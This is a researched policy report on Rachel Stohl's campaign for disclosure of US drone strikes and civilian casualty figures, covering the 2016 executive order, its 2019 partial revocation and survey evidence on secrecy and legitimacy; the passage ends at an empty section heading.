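# Rachel Stohl on transparency and civilian casualty reporting for US drone strikes

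## Secret strikes and Stohl's first calls for disclosure, 2013 to early 2016

Rachel Stohl is an arms-policy researcher and a long-standing critic of the secrecy around US drone strikes, which the CIA and the armed forces carry out. The Stimson Center, a nonpartisan think tank in Washington, listed her as its Senior Vice President of Research Programs in April 2026. According to her Stimson biography, she worked at the Center for Defense Information from 1998 to 2009 and then advised the United Nations process on the Arms Trade Treaty. From 2013 she directed Stimson's work on drone policy. She argued that the United States should disclose its lethal strikes, the rules behind them and the civilians they kill, because secrecy undermines the strikes' legitimacy and because other states will copy US practice.

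### Strikes outside war zones

The practice Stohl set out to change began in November 2002, when a CIA drone killed six men in a car in Yemen. Strikes began in Pakistan in 2004, and a small number followed later in Somalia. Drone strikes were rare under George W. Bush and became routine under Barack Obama, peaking in Pakistan in 2010 and in Yemen in 2012. The political scientist Sarah Kreps estimated in April 2014 that the United States had carried out 465 targeted killings away from battlefields since 2002, about 98 per cent of them with drones. Outside counts put the number of strikes during Obama's two terms, which ended in January 2017, at more than 550. The CIA carried out most of the drone strikes and the military carried out the rest.

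Nobody outside the US government could say with confidence how many people the strikes had killed. The Stimson Center's *Recommendations and Report of the Task Force on US Drone Policy* (2014), the first product of Stohl's project, cited estimates of 2,000 to 4,000 dead in Pakistan over ten years and several hundred in Yemen. It also gave the London-based Bureau of Investigative Journalism's range of 416 to 951 civilians killed in Pakistan. According to Common Dreams' *6 Months After Obama Promised to Divulge More on Drones* (2013), US officials said that year that the government had its own count of civilian deaths and that there was a "wide gap" between it and the independent figures, but they would not release it. Pakistan's government had by then given three totals: 400, 147 and 67.

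"Areas of active hostilities" is the US government's term for the places it treats as war zones. In mid-2016 these were Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, though the list changes and has not always been public. Outside such areas, strikes had to meet the Presidential Policy Guidance (PPG), rules that Obama adopted in May 2013. The target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible. Officials also needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill civilians.

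These tests concern what officials believe before a strike. Only an investigation and a count of the dead can show afterwards whether the officials were right, and the government published no count. It kept the PPG classified and gave the public a fact sheet, which Truthout found unclear about what "extraordinary circumstances" and "lawful" meant.

### The CIA and the military

How much Congress and the public learned about a strike depended partly on who carried it out. The CIA acts under Title 50 of the US Code, while the armed forces act mainly under Title 10. CIA drone strikes were covert action, which the statute defines as activity abroad in which the government does not intend its role to be "apparent or acknowledged publicly". The president must authorise covert action in a formal "finding". The CIA may limit advance notice to eight members of Congress: the party leaders in both chambers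 and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. The full intelligence committees are told afterwards, and the rest of Congress need not be told.

Although the law bars the military from covert action, the military could still strike suspected al-Qaeda members in secret and never acknowledge it. This was because "traditional military activities" fall outside the legal definition of covert action, and the United States considered itself in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda. The military reported to the armed services committees, which are separate from the intelligence committees. A 2013 statute required the Pentagon to notify the armed services committees after every targeted strike outside Afghanistan and to explain how it chose targets. By June 2014 the Pentagon had not fully complied.

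The split left gaps in what even legislators with clearances could learn. In February 2014 Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, tried to arrange a joint classified hearing with CIA and military officials. The White House refused to give the committee the clearances it needed to hear about the CIA's programme. Yet the CIA and the military usually planned strikes together, so the executive branch could in principle assign an operation to whichever had the more accommodating committee.

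Outsiders knew more about the military's procedures than about the CIA's. The Pentagon had described how it vets targets, what its lawyers do and how it reviews strikes afterwards. It was unclear who checked the CIA's targets or who answered for its mistakes.

### The 2014 task force

In his February 2013 State of the Union address, President Obama pledged to be "more transparent to the American people and to the world" about targeted killing, and John Brennan, then the nominee for CIA director, said the United States should acknowledge when it killed the wrong person, as Just Security recounted. The Stimson Center presented its task force as a response to Obama's call for a wider debate, which he made in a May 2013 speech.

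The task force worked for a year and reported in June 2014. Its co-chairs were John Abizaid, a retired general who had led US Central Command, and Rosa Brooks, a Georgetown law professor and former Pentagon official. The other eight members included a former general counsel of the CIA and a former deputy director of its Counterterrorism Center. Stohl directed the project, but the conclusions are those of the task force members.

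The members did not oppose drones. They thought the government's legal theories plausible and rejected the charge that the strikes were simply illegal. They also wrote that the complaint about excessive civilian deaths had "little basis in fact", because a drone can watch a target for days and let its operators tell civilians from fighters better than a jet pilot can. They were confident in this judgement even though the official casualty figures were still secret.

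The task force argued that secrecy undermined accountability. Voters could not evaluate a programme without knowing where the strikes fell, how often, or whom they killed. Legislators who received briefings could not share the details with colleagues or constituents, and the task force thought policies that escape scrutiny are more likely to be bad. Villagers in Yemen or Pakistan were even worse off, because they could not know whether renting a building to a militant, or housing a relative who belonged to an armed group, was enough to make them a target, and they had no court in which to contest the intelligence.

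The members added that allies who doubt the legality of the strikes may withhold intelligence for fear of liability in their own courts. In a February 2014 resolution, passed 534 to 49, the European Parliament had condemned the strikes and complained that the lack of transparency made civilian deaths hard to estimate. Obama had made much the same argument at West Point a month before the task force reported, saying that when the government cannot explain its actions publicly, "we erode legitimacy with our partners and our people".

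Some of the evidence concerns the strikes themselves more than the secrecy around them. The task force quoted Stanley McChrystal, the former commander in Afghanistan, on how deeply people hate drones, even where they have never seen one. It also noted that killing a real militant can embitter that person's tribe. Publishing casualty figures would do little to reduce either kind of resentment.

The warning about wider wars started from the fact that a drone puts no pilot at risk, so a government may pursue targets that it would not have thought worth a raid or a manned aircraft. An adversary may likewise feel freer to shoot down a drone than a crewed plane, which could set off retaliation. And since many of the militants are fighting over local quarrels that missiles cannot settle, the threat persists, and so does the pressure to keep striking. The members expected other states to imitate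 the practice. They imagined Russia killing opponents of its annexation of Crimea, then using Washington's language to call them terrorists and decline to produce evidence for fear of exposing its sources.

The task force accepted that there were good reasons for some secrecy. Disclosure can expose surveillance methods, endanger informants, send targets into hiding and embarrass governments that allowed strikes only on condition of silence. Its answer was to separate the time before a strike from the time after. Five of its eight recommendations bear on disclosure:

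- The government should review the costs and benefits of its strikes and publish an unclassified version.
- It should acknowledge strikes promptly afterwards, as a rule, and recheck every decision to stay silent at least once a year. It should stop promising foreign governments secrecy. The president should release the approximate number and location of strikes, the number of dead and their affiliations, the number and identities of civilians killed, and the division between CIA and military strikes. A separate public report should explain the legal basis.
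- Responsibility for strikes should pass, with rare exceptions, from the CIA to the military.
- An independent commission, with access to documents and officials, should examine past strikes and publish a yearly unclassified report.
- The United States should work with allies on international norms for lethal force outside battlefields, including clear and public rules.

The other three dealt with drone technology, export controls and civilian airspace.

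Human rights advocates welcomed the report with reservations. Rodriguez, in *Stimson Center Releases Report on Drone Policy*, a post for the group Human Rights First, agreed that the CIA should give up the strikes but pointed out that the military's Joint Special Operations Command could also operate with little public oversight. Transferring the strikes to the military would bring openness only if the government also released more information. The task force's account of unacknowledged military strikes supports that objection. Rodriguez also thought the task force members were too ready to treat every terrorist threat as part of a war, when they should first have established whether an armed conflict existed.

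### Eighteen months of waiting

In April 2015 Obama announced that a US strike in the Afghanistan–Pakistan border region had killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. He ordered a full review. Such admissions were rare, but the government still did not give the precise location or confirm that a drone had carried out the strike.

By June the plan to move strikes to the military had stalled. An official quoted by Common Dreams (2015) called it a "classic example of the bureaucracies resisting even the president". Part of the difficulty was Pakistan, where the CIA could operate without the open consent that a military strike might need.

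In October 2015 the news site the Intercept published the "Drone Papers", leaked documents on military strikes in Somalia and Yemen that were the largest disclosure of the period. Stohl, in a National Interest article that the Stimson Center reprinted, doubted that they would change much. The documents said little about the CIA's programme in Pakistan, Congress had shown no desire for a fight, and the public was content, with 58 per cent of Americans backing the strikes in a Pew poll that May, against 56 per cent in early 2013. Those figures narrow her claim about legitimacy, because the strikes had majority support at home despite the secrecy, so any legitimacy they lost through it was lost mostly abroad. She still asked for strike data, arguing that nobody could judge the programme's results without it.

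### The report card of February 2016

On 23 February 2016 Stimson published Stohl's *Grading Progress on U.S. Drone Policy*. Task force members gave input, but the task force as a whole did not endorse the report, according to the Stimson Center's press release, *Obama Administration Receives Poor Grades On Reforming U.S. Drone Policy* (2016). Stohl graded progress on twelve goals, which were the eight recommendations and four sub-recommendations. An A meant that the administration had carried out every element, and an F meant that she could see no progress. She gave a U, for "unknown", where the public record was too thin to judge.

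| Recommendation | Grade |
|---|---|
| 1. Strategic review of strikes | U |
| 2. Transparency | D |
| – acknowledging strikes abroad | C |
| – releasing information on strikes | F |
| – public report on the legal basis | F |
| 3. Moving strikes from the CIA to the military | D |
| 4. Oversight and accountability | F, with one sub-goal at U |
| 5. International norms | D |
| 6. Technology review and strategy | U |
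| 7. Export and aviation rules | C |
| 8. Drones in US airspace | C |

The administration got an F for information because it had not published even aggregate numbers of strikes and deaths. It got another F for the legal basis because it had released few documents, mostly under court order. On oversight, Stohl cited its continued refusal to release the justifications for the programme and the lack of an independent commission. The best marks went largely to exports and domestic airspace, which she called the bright spots, "if one can call a C a bright spot".

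Stohl graded the government against a list that her own project had drawn up, using only public information. In *Grading the Obama Administration's Progress on Drone Policy*, her article for the legal site Lawfare, Stohl (2016) conceded that officials might have taken further steps that remained classified. This weakens her assessment of oversight, since internal review could have improved without the public knowing. It does not affect the two failing grades for disclosure, which depend on what the public can see.

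Stohl named six things that Obama could still do before leaving office:

1. Release the PPG.
2. Carry out and publish a strategic review of the strikes, with their costs and benefits.
3. Publish the legal framework, including memos from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, the CIA and the Pentagon.
4. Release past strike data, at least in aggregate: how many strikes in each place, how many casualties, and who carried them out.
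5. Set out ideas for an international legal framework and a process for negotiating it.
6. Propose new limits on which drones fall under the strictest arms-export rules.

The fourth step, which called only for totals, was narrower than the task force's 2014 recommendation, which covered the identities of dead civilians and the affiliations of everyone killed. In a USA Today column that the Stimson Center reprinted, Stohl shortened the list to the PPG, the legal memos and the data. She argued that releasing the PPG would at least let Americans and allies understand the basic framework for the strikes.

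The administration said it was already moving towards greater oversight and accountability. Stohl answered in Lawfare that there were few examples of this in practice, and that Obama risked a legacy "long on rhetoric but short on substance". When NPR put the report card to a senior official, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2016), the official defended the conduct of the strikes, saying that the White House went to "extraordinary lengths" to avoid civilian casualties and obeyed the law of war. That may have been true, but the government withheld the figures that could have supported it. "Even on the most basic levels, what is the program doing, we don't know," Stohl told NPR. Days earlier, government lawyers had resisted in a federal appeals court a demand by the American Civil Liberties Union for summary data on the strikes.

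Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, had just defended the campaign in the New York Times as the "most precise and effective application of firepower" in the history of war. Stohl responded by asking how anyone could evaluate the campaign's success without data, as Watkins (2016) reported in *US failing to explain deadly drone policy*. She told Common Dreams that a government that says "just trust us" lets others say it too, a point about precedent that she would develop later.

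Within a month the White House was preparing to release figures for combatants and noncombatants killed outside declared war zones. *Transparency in the drone wars* (2016), an editorial in Pakistan's Express Tribune, called the plan "too little, too late". The numbers came out on 1 July, alongside an executive order that required them every year.

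## The 2016 reporting order and its revocation in 2019

Lisa Monaco, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, had promised the figures on 7 March 2016, thirteen days after Stohl's report card. In a speech that PBS reported, she called transparency "the best way to maintain the legitimacy of our counterterrorism actions", which was close to Stohl's argument. Monaco said the government would publish figures every year, though Obama's successor would be free to stop.

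Stohl (2016), in *It’s Time for Transparency in the US Lethal Drone Program*, an article of 16 June for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, set out what the release would have to contain if outsiders were to learn anything from it:

- how the government investigates a strike afterwards
- the criteria for classing a dead person as a combatant or a civilian
- the armed group to which each dead person allegedly belonged
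- the place and date of strikes
- the policy on payments when civilians die

With this information, she argued, Washington could talk more realistically with allies about the "de facto standard" it was setting for other countries.

### What the order required

The White House's *Executive Order 13732* (2016) covers more than reporting. Section 2 applies to all US operations that use force, inside and outside war zones. Before an attack, agencies must train personnel to protect civilians, acquire surveillance systems and weapons that help spare them, and take feasible precautions, such as warning residents or changing the time of the attack. Afterwards, they must review or investigate incidents that harmed civilians, and consider credible information from partner governments and nongovernmental organisations. They must also acknowledge US responsibility and offer condolences, including ex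 gratia payments (money given without admitting legal liability), to the injured and the families of the dead.

Much of this was existing practice. A former State Department official who helped write the order explained in Just Security's *Reflecting on the Civilian Casualty Executive Order* that Section 2 grew out of lessons from Afghanistan, which the military's Joint Staff had collected in 2013. The duties came with qualifications such as "consistent with mission objectives". Section 5 ruled out any right enforceable in court, so a bereaved family in Yemen could not use the order to sue for an investigation or a payment.

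The duty to acknowledge deaths departed most from past practice in strikes outside war zones. In the New York Times report *U.S. Reveals Death Toll From Airstrikes Outside War Zones*, Savage and Shane (2016) noted that the United States had so far publicly accepted responsibility for only two civilian deaths in such strikes, those of the hostages Weinstein and Lo Porto. In the *Coalition letter to President Obama on Implementation of Executive Order* (2016), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups asked Obama that October to investigate ten earlier drone strikes as well.

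Section 3 required the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who oversees the US intelligence agencies, to report each year on strikes by any US agency against terrorist targets outside areas of active hostilities. By 1 May, the DNI had to publish the number of strikes in the previous calendar year and the government's estimates of the combatants and noncombatants killed. The DNI also had to describe in general terms how agencies reached the estimates and, where feasible, why they differed from credible outside reports. Section 3 did not require dates, places, names or the agency responsible. From the second report onwards, the DNI could withhold anything that would endanger intelligence sources and methods.

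### Stimson's share of the credit

In a notice about a British think-tank award, the Stimson Center wrote that the "continued spotlight" from Stohl and the centre had "resulted in adoption of increased transparency measures". The timing gives this claim some support, since Stohl's February 2016 list of six steps included releasing aggregate strike data and the PPG, and the government had released both by the end of August.

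Others were pressing for the same things, and some had more leverage. The government released the PPG in redacted form because a court ordered it to, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *US Presidential Policy Guidance*. The ACLU had been suing for summary strike data for some time. Insiders said the government released the casualty figures in direct response to pressure from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and other groups that count the dead, according to a Bureau article that TRANSCEND Media Service reposted. A senior official told Savage and Shane that Obama himself wanted to dispel suspicion and so strengthen support for a tool he expected to keep needing.

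Stohl's project probably added to the pressure, and its task force included people officials would have found hard to dismiss. But there is no public evidence that the project was decisive.

### The two summaries

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published the first figures on the day Obama signed the order. Its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) gives three figures for a period of almost seven years. The summary defines a noncombatant as someone who may not lawfully be the object of attack, which excludes members of enemy forces, people taking a direct part in hostilities and anyone the United States may target in self-defence.

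ODNI released the figures for 2016 on 19 January 2017, the day before Obama left office and more than three months early. Its *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017) is the only report the government ever issued under Section 3, since the earlier figures came out on Obama's separate instruction.

| Period | Strikes | Combatants killed | Noncombatants killed | Noncombatants killed per strike |
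|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2009 to 31 December 2015 | 473 | 2,372–2,581 | 64–116 | 0.14–0.25 |
| 2016 | 53 | 431–441 | 1 | 0.02 |

On these figures, one noncombatant died for every four to seven strikes up to 2015, and one died in 53 strikes in 2016. Stricter rules after 2013 and a change of targets may each explain part of the fall. Grossman (2019), in *Trump Cancels Drone Strike Civilian Casualty Report*, pointed out that strikes in Somalia rose steeply in 2016 and that the militants there used training camps away from civilians. Combatant deaths per strike also rose, from about five to about eight, as expected if more strikes hit camps. ODNI did not break down either summary by country or give yearly figures for 2009 to 2015, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall each explanation accounts for.

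Independent groups counted far more civilian deaths than the government did. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's range for 2009 to 2015 was 380 to 801, about six times the official range. ODNI acknowledged that outside estimates ran from more than 200 to slightly more than 900.

Grossman, who teaches international relations, combined data from the Bureau and the think tank New America for Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. He estimated that 546 to 594 drone strikes killed 218 to 804 civilians there from 2009 to 2016, or roughly 0.4 to 1.4 per strike. The two official summaries together give 0.12 to 0.22 civilian deaths per strike. The comparison is rough because the official totals include some strikes by crewed aircraft and are not limited to those three countries.

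The official and independent counts are much closer on the number of strikes and total deaths. The government counted 526 strikes, slightly below Grossman's range. It counted about 2,900 to 3,100 deaths, including combatants, which is near the bottom of Grossman's range of 2,999 to 5,196. At the low end, then, they differ mostly on which of the dead were civilians.

ODNI attributed the gap between its figures and outside estimates to the government's better information. It said analysts could use video, intercepted communications and informants to tell when a man whom a newspaper called a civilian had given orders in an armed group or done a soldier's work for it. ODNI added that terrorist groups planted false stories in the local media on which some outside estimates relied. It denied treating every man of military age near a target as a combatant, a practice the New York Times had reported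 in 2012, and said its range of noncombatant deaths included people whose status it could not establish. In 2019, Grossman still blamed the gap on the practice of counting military-age men near a target as combatants.

Nobody outside the government could settle the matter from totals alone. Savage and Shane cited two notorious strikes, in Yemen in December 2009 and in Pakistan in March 2011. The civilian deaths alleged in those two strikes seem to exceed 64, the government's low figure for all 473 strikes. Officials may have classed many of the dead as fighters or rejected the reported death tolls. If the government had published a date and place for each figure, researchers could have found out which, and gone back to witnesses. For 2016, ODNI reported no discrepancies with "credible" outside reports, but it did not identify the reports it had found credible.

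The vagueness was deliberate. According to the former State Department official, some in the government feared that outsiders could use detailed figures to identify particular covert strikes, so the drafters settled on a single range for all agencies. Just Security's legal analysis *The government’s treatment of civilian casualties in counterterrorism operations* found no reason to doubt the government's good faith, and cited the risk to informants, who supply much of the evidence about who died. That risk is a good reason to withhold evidence about individuals, but a weaker one for merging seven years into one figure, especially when Section 3 required yearly totals from 2016 onwards.

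### Stohl's verdict on the order

Stohl welcomed the order and the figures as a step in the right direction. In *Halfway To Transparency On Drone Strikes* (Stohl, 2016), an article for Breaking Defense, she asked the administration to also report the number of strikes and casualties in each place and who had carried out the strikes, for past years as well as future ones. She thought the government was still asking the public to take its word.

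She also wrote that the administration had not explained how it identified noncombatants. This is slightly overstated, since ODNI had defined the term and listed the kinds of evidence it used, but it had not said how much evidence an analyst needed before classifying someone killed as a fighter. The release partly supplied the review procedures and the criteria, two of the five things she had asked for in June. It gave no places, dates or armed groups, and the order directed agencies to offer payments but set out no policy for making them.

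By November she was harsher, writing in a Cipher Brief article that the Stimson Center reprinted that the PPG, now public, described how officials reached a decision but used vague and at times contradictory terms and did not explain the legal standards. She warned that the next president would inherit a policy that "seemingly offers other countries a blank check" for drone operations on doubtful legal grounds.

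The release did not bring the trust that Obama wanted. Grossman wrote that few drone researchers took the official numbers seriously, and human rights groups doubted them from the first day. This fits Stohl's earlier statement that bare totals would not be enough. Her larger claim, that detailed figures would strengthen the strikes' legitimacy, remained untested.

### Looser rules and a missed deadline

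In 2017 President Trump replaced the PPG with his own rules. When the New York Times reported the plan that September, Stohl said in a Stimson Center statement that it kept a surprising amount of Obama's policy, including the requirement of near certainty that civilians would not die. She thought dropping the "imminent threat" test and widening the active conflict zones could lead to more strikes.

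The written rules that the Trump administration (2017) adopted support Stohl's account. They allowed strikes on groups engaged in "ongoing hostilities" against the United States, whether or not those groups posed an imminent threat, and kept the requirement of near certainty that noncombatants would not be harmed. But a later review under President Biden found that the rules for particular countries often required near certainty only for women and children and accepted "reasonable certainty" for civilian men, according to a New York Times report carried by Gulf News. Stohl could not have known this in 2017. The Trump administration refused to publish the rules and later refused even to acknowledge that they existed. The public saw them in 2021 only because the ACLU and the New York Times had sued.

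In 2017, Trump also declared parts of Yemen and Somalia areas of active hostilities, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Trump rolls back transparency on civilian drone deaths* (2019). Section 3 of the order did not cover such areas, so a president could reduce what the report covered by relabelling territory, without changing the order.

The administration did not publish the report for 2017, which was due on 1 May 2018. According to Common Dreams (2018), a White House spokesman said that the order was "under review" and that the president might modify or rescind it. The monitoring group Airwars quoted an official explanation that the requirement was based on Obama-era policies, many of which the administration had dropped "to allow the warfighter to better pursue the evolving terrorist threat". The order was still in force, but under Section 5 nobody could enforce it.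 In July 2016 a commentary in Common Dreams had predicted that a successor who retreated from yearly disclosure would have to explain the decision to Congress. Trump did not do so until ten months after the missed deadline, when he sent a short letter.

### Was Section 3 superfluous?

On 6 March 2019 Trump revoked Section 3 of the 2016 order and left the rest in place. The revocation cites Section 1057 of the defence authorisation act for 2018, which requires the Pentagon to report to Congress each year on the civilians its operations kill or injure. Human Rights First and other campaigners had lobbied for that section. The National Security Council said the revocation removed "superfluous reporting requirements" that distracted intelligence staff (Vinopal, 2019, *How Trump changed the Obama-era rule on reporting civilian airstrike deaths*). Trump was more careful in his letter to Congress,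 calling the Pentagon's report "more comprehensive in certain ways".

The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection With United States Military Operations* (2019) reproduces the statute, which allows a direct comparison:

| | Section 3 | Section 1057, as amended in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies | All, including the CIA | Department of Defense only |
| Area | Outside areas of active hostilities | Worldwide |
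| Strikes counted | All strikes on terrorist targets | Only operations known or reasonably suspected to have harmed civilians |
| Combatant deaths | One total | Required for each listed operation |
| Civilian harm | Deaths, as one total | Deaths and injuries, by operation |
| Detail | None by incident | Date, place and type of operation |
| Legal force | Executive order; a president can revoke it | Statute; only Congress can repeal it, though it had a five-year limit |
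| Power to withhold | To protect sources and methods | Classified annex; no publication if the Secretary of Defense certifies a security threat |

The White House had a good case that Section 3 was no longer needed for reporting civilians killed by the military. The Pentagon's 2019 report records, for example, that an air operation at Mishraq village on 14 May 2018 killed 13 civilians. Journalists can investigate an entry like that, and reporting under Section 3 never included one. The former State Department official accepted that the Pentagon's portion of Section 3 had become largely redundant.

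The argument does not hold for CIA strikes, which Section 1057 does not cover. In a Politico report excerpted by the Stimson Center, experts said the DNI's summary had been the main source of official information about CIA drone strikes. The agency was seeking to carry out more strikes in Africa at the time, according to Vinopal.

The government also stopped reporting the total number of strikes, so nobody can calculate deaths per strike from official data. Just Security's *Trump's Revocation of Reporting on Lethal Strikes* stated that the statute did not cover combatant deaths. In fact, the statute requires an estimate of them for each listed operation, but the Pentagon did not supply one in 2019, so critics were right that the public would not see these figures. The Pentagon said that it did not systematically count enemy dead and that a running body count could mislead, as in Vietnam.

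Section 1057 also requires the Pentagon to state whether each operation took place inside a "declared theater of active armed conflict", which could have preserved the distinction on which Section 3 was based. But for 2018 the Pentagon put Libya, Somalia and Yemen in that category along with Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, so every incident it listed was inside a declared theater. Another former official who had worked on Section 3 argued in Just Security that strikes away from conventional war zones needed separate figures because the government claimed to meet higher standards there. The former official also valued the DNI's role as a check, since under Section 1057 the department that carries out the strikes also assesses them.

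Section 1057 was harder to abolish than the 2016 order because it was a statute, and the Pentagon, by then renamed the Department of War, still issued the report for 2025. The statute's weakness was that it let the Pentagon withhold information. Air Force Times (2019) reported a concern that the administration might use the classified annex or the Secretary's certificate to hide figures it had previously released. The certificate is the greater risk because it could keep the whole report from the public, whereas the unclassified version must address every required item even when there is an annex.

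If the Pentagon published its civilian deaths by incident and the DNI published a total for all agencies, a reader could subtract one from the other and estimate the CIA's share. The former State Department official suggested that concern about this could have been behind the revocation. If so, the administration cancelled Section 3 because of the information it added to the Pentagon's report, which is hard to reconcile with calling it superfluous.

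### Grossman's case that little was lost

Grossman thought the alarm over the revocation was exaggerated, because the official figures had never been believable. By his calculation, civilians made up 2.27 to 3.73 per cent of the dead from 2009 to 2016 in the official figures, compared with 7.27 to 15.47 per cent in the independent data. He also argued that the public could still consult the independent counts, that Congress would still receive the Pentagon's report, and that the news media reported serious mistakes anyway, such as a strike on a wedding party in Yemen.

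The last two points do not hold for every strike. The Pentagon's report omits CIA strikes. The Bureau counted eight civilian deaths in Yemen and Somalia in 2018 but called that figure almost certainly too low, because little information came out of remote areas.

An official number can also be useful when it is wrong. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism wrote that the summaries "gave us a figure we could challenge", and the ACLU's *Keeping Civilian Drone Deaths Secret Keeps Them Going* (2019) defended the reporting requirement as valuable despite its many shortcomings. Grossman largely agreed, opposing the revocation in principle and crediting the 2016 order with exposing the gap between the government's numbers and everyone else's.

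His own article contains a good example of how official totals could be useful. The BBC had reported 2,243 drone strikes in Trump's first two years, more than in all eight of Obama's. Grossman showed that most of them were in Afghanistan, and that strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia had changed much less. He had to rely on press-based counts, which put the number of strikes in those three countries since January 2017 between 195 and 282.

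Adam Schiff, who chaired the House intelligence committee, called the revocation a "troubling retreat from transparency" and promised legislation to make the intelligence agencies report.

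## Stohl's case on legitimacy and precedent, 2018 to 2021

In *An Action Plan on U.S. Drone Policy*, published on 7 June 2018, the Stimson Center asked the Trump administration to keep Section 3, which Trump cancelled nine months later. The yearly figures were already five weeks late when the plan appeared. Stohl directed the project, with Shannon Dick as research associate. Eleven outside experts advised as individuals, including Hina Shamsi of the ACLU and John Bellinger, the State Department's legal adviser under George W. Bush. Stimson is responsible for the text.

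### The Action Plan

Strikes increased while official information about them became scarcer. Trump authorised at least 80 strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia in his first year, compared with 49 during Bush's whole presidency, according to the think tank New America.

Stimson's argument began with how little outsiders could check about the strikes. Whether a strike in Yemen or Somalia was lawful depended on who the target was and which body of law applied. The government said the law of war applied. Many critics said it was human rights law, which permits killing only to prevent an imminent threat to life. Because the government would not release information about its targets and investigators could seldom reach the sites, outsiders struggled to apply either body of law to a particular attack. They also could not tell whether the strikes were achieving their purpose.

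Stimson concluded that secrecy undermines the legitimacy of the strikes and "implies that the United States has something to hide". "Legitimacy" here can mean that a strike is lawful and justified, which outsiders cannot judge without facts, or that people accept it, which surveys can measure.

Stimson also warned that the United States could lose the cooperation of partner governments and local people. It attributed this risk more to looser rules and more frequent strikes than to secrecy, since a population turns against the United States when strikes go wrong.

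The Action Plan also restated Stohl's argument about precedent, which she repeated in her own name in *Drone Strikes Expand, Hustling the US Down a Risky Path* (2018), an article for Defense One. She wrote that US practice affected how allies, partners and even enemies used drones.

Stimson's remedy was a general rule that the administration should make every strike public, along with its legal and policy justification and any civilian harm. Serious national security considerations might justify leaving a strike unacknowledged, but only as a "rare exception". Stimson did not say who should decide on exceptions. Its more specific proposals included the following:

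- The government should publish the number and location of all drone strikes each year, and the number and location of combatants and noncombatants killed.
- The DNI's office should arrange independent reviews of strikes where public and official accounts of civilian deaths differ significantly, and share the results.
- Congress should require a report on civilians killed in CIA operations as well as military ones.
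- The administration should assess the long-term effects of the strikes and disclose how it measures success.
- The DNI and the Pentagon should write rules for giving drone video and other intelligence to foreign forces that carry out their own strikes, and declassify as much of those rules as possible.

Stimson set aside autonomous weapons, which could attack without human control, for reasons of space and scope.

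Stohl's *America Must Update Its Lethal Drone Policy* (The National Interest, 2018) describes a case that shows why she wanted independent reviews. By her account, a drone strike in Yemen in March 2018 killed five members of the Manthari family. The Pentagon said that the dead were terrorists and that no civilians were present, but relatives, tribal leaders and human rights groups said the men were innocent civilians. The Pentagon had already acknowledged the strike and given a casualty assessment, so a rule requiring only publication would not have settled the dispute.

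Stimson argued that a government with good enough intelligence to kill someone should also be able to assess the harm afterwards. That does not necessarily follow, because analysts may have watched a target for weeks and still know nothing about a passenger in the same car. Stimson had become more cautious about what drones can do. The 2014 task force thought drones helped operators to spare civilians, but the Action Plan attributes civilian deaths to the rules and intelligence behind a strike and treats the aircraft as making no inherent difference.

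### Does secrecy cost the strikes support?

Paul Lushenko's *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022), a survey experiment in the Texas National Security Review, measured how Americans judge strikes. In March 2021, 555 people recruited online read about a fictional country whose drone strike abroad killed a terrorist and one civilian. Some read that the country used drones as a battlefield tactic, and others that drones were a pillar of its national strategy. Some read that allies approved its strikes, and others that it consulted nobody. A control group received none of these details. Respondents then rated the strike's moral legitimacy from 1 to 10.

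The average rating across the experimental groups was 6.2. Allied approval raised the rating by nearly a point when the country used drones tactically. It did not raise the rating when drones were central to the country's strategy, which is closer to the US strikes outside war zones that Stohl wrote about. Respondents' general support for using force abroad mattered more than either factor. The sample was younger, whiter and better educated than the country as a whole.

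These results give some support to independent review, which is also a form of outside control. They provide no direct evidence about secrecy, because Lushenko told every respondent about the strike and the civilian's death.

In *Why So Secretive?* (2020), Myrick tested how secrecy affects Americans' ratings of their government's actions. In November 2018 she ran three experiments, each with 1,000 US adults, about American help for rebels fighting a dictator or American intervention in a civil war that threatened to spread. Respondents read either that the government had informed the public or that it had kept the operation completely secret. They rated the government's actions on a seven-point scale, then rated them again after learning whether the operation had succeeded.

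| Experiment | Fall in approval due to secrecy, outcome unknown | Fall due to secrecy, outcome known | Rise due to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weapons and money, or a small force | 0.60 | 0.16 | 1.20 |
| 2. A small force, in some cases against public opinion | 0.57 | 0.29 | 1.21 |
| 3. As in 1, but secrecy brought no military advantage | 0.89 | 0.55 | 1.19 |

Americans preferred openness, but success mattered 2.5 to 6.5 times as much, even though every respondent learned that many civilians had died. The preference was strongest in the third experiment, which is the closest to Stohl's case because she mainly wanted disclosure after a strike, when silence can no longer help it succeed. The public seldom knows whether a drone campaign is working, so the ratings respondents gave before learning the outcome may be the better guide. Still, Myrick did not ask about drone strikes, and the effects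 of secrecy were modest.

Secrecy can even work in a government's favour. In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) found that people gave secret information more weight than public information in foreign policy decisions, apparently because they took secrecy as a sign of quality. This is nearly the opposite of suspecting that the government has something to hide. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) describes two experiments with nationally representative samples in which messages from anonymous officials raised support for covert action more than attributed messages did, because people inferred that the operation was succeeding. A government may therefore gain more support at home by leaking information than by publishing it.

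None of these studies surveyed people in the countries where the US carried out the strikes. Lushenko cites fieldwork by Neha Ansari, who interviewed 116 people in Pakistan with experience of the US strikes and found that Obama's stricter rules had improved their view of the strikes. Since the government kept the full rules and its casualty figures secret until 2016, the fall in civilian deaths is a more likely reason for the change than openness.

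There is little independent evidence about how civilian casualties affect cooperation from partner governments. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, lists weaker cooperation from host governments as one consequence, but its source is the 2014 task force report that Stohl's own project produced.

Survey research therefore only weakly supports Stohl's claim about public acceptance. It has no bearing on her other point, that outsiders need facts to judge whether a strike was lawful.

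### Did other states follow the US example?

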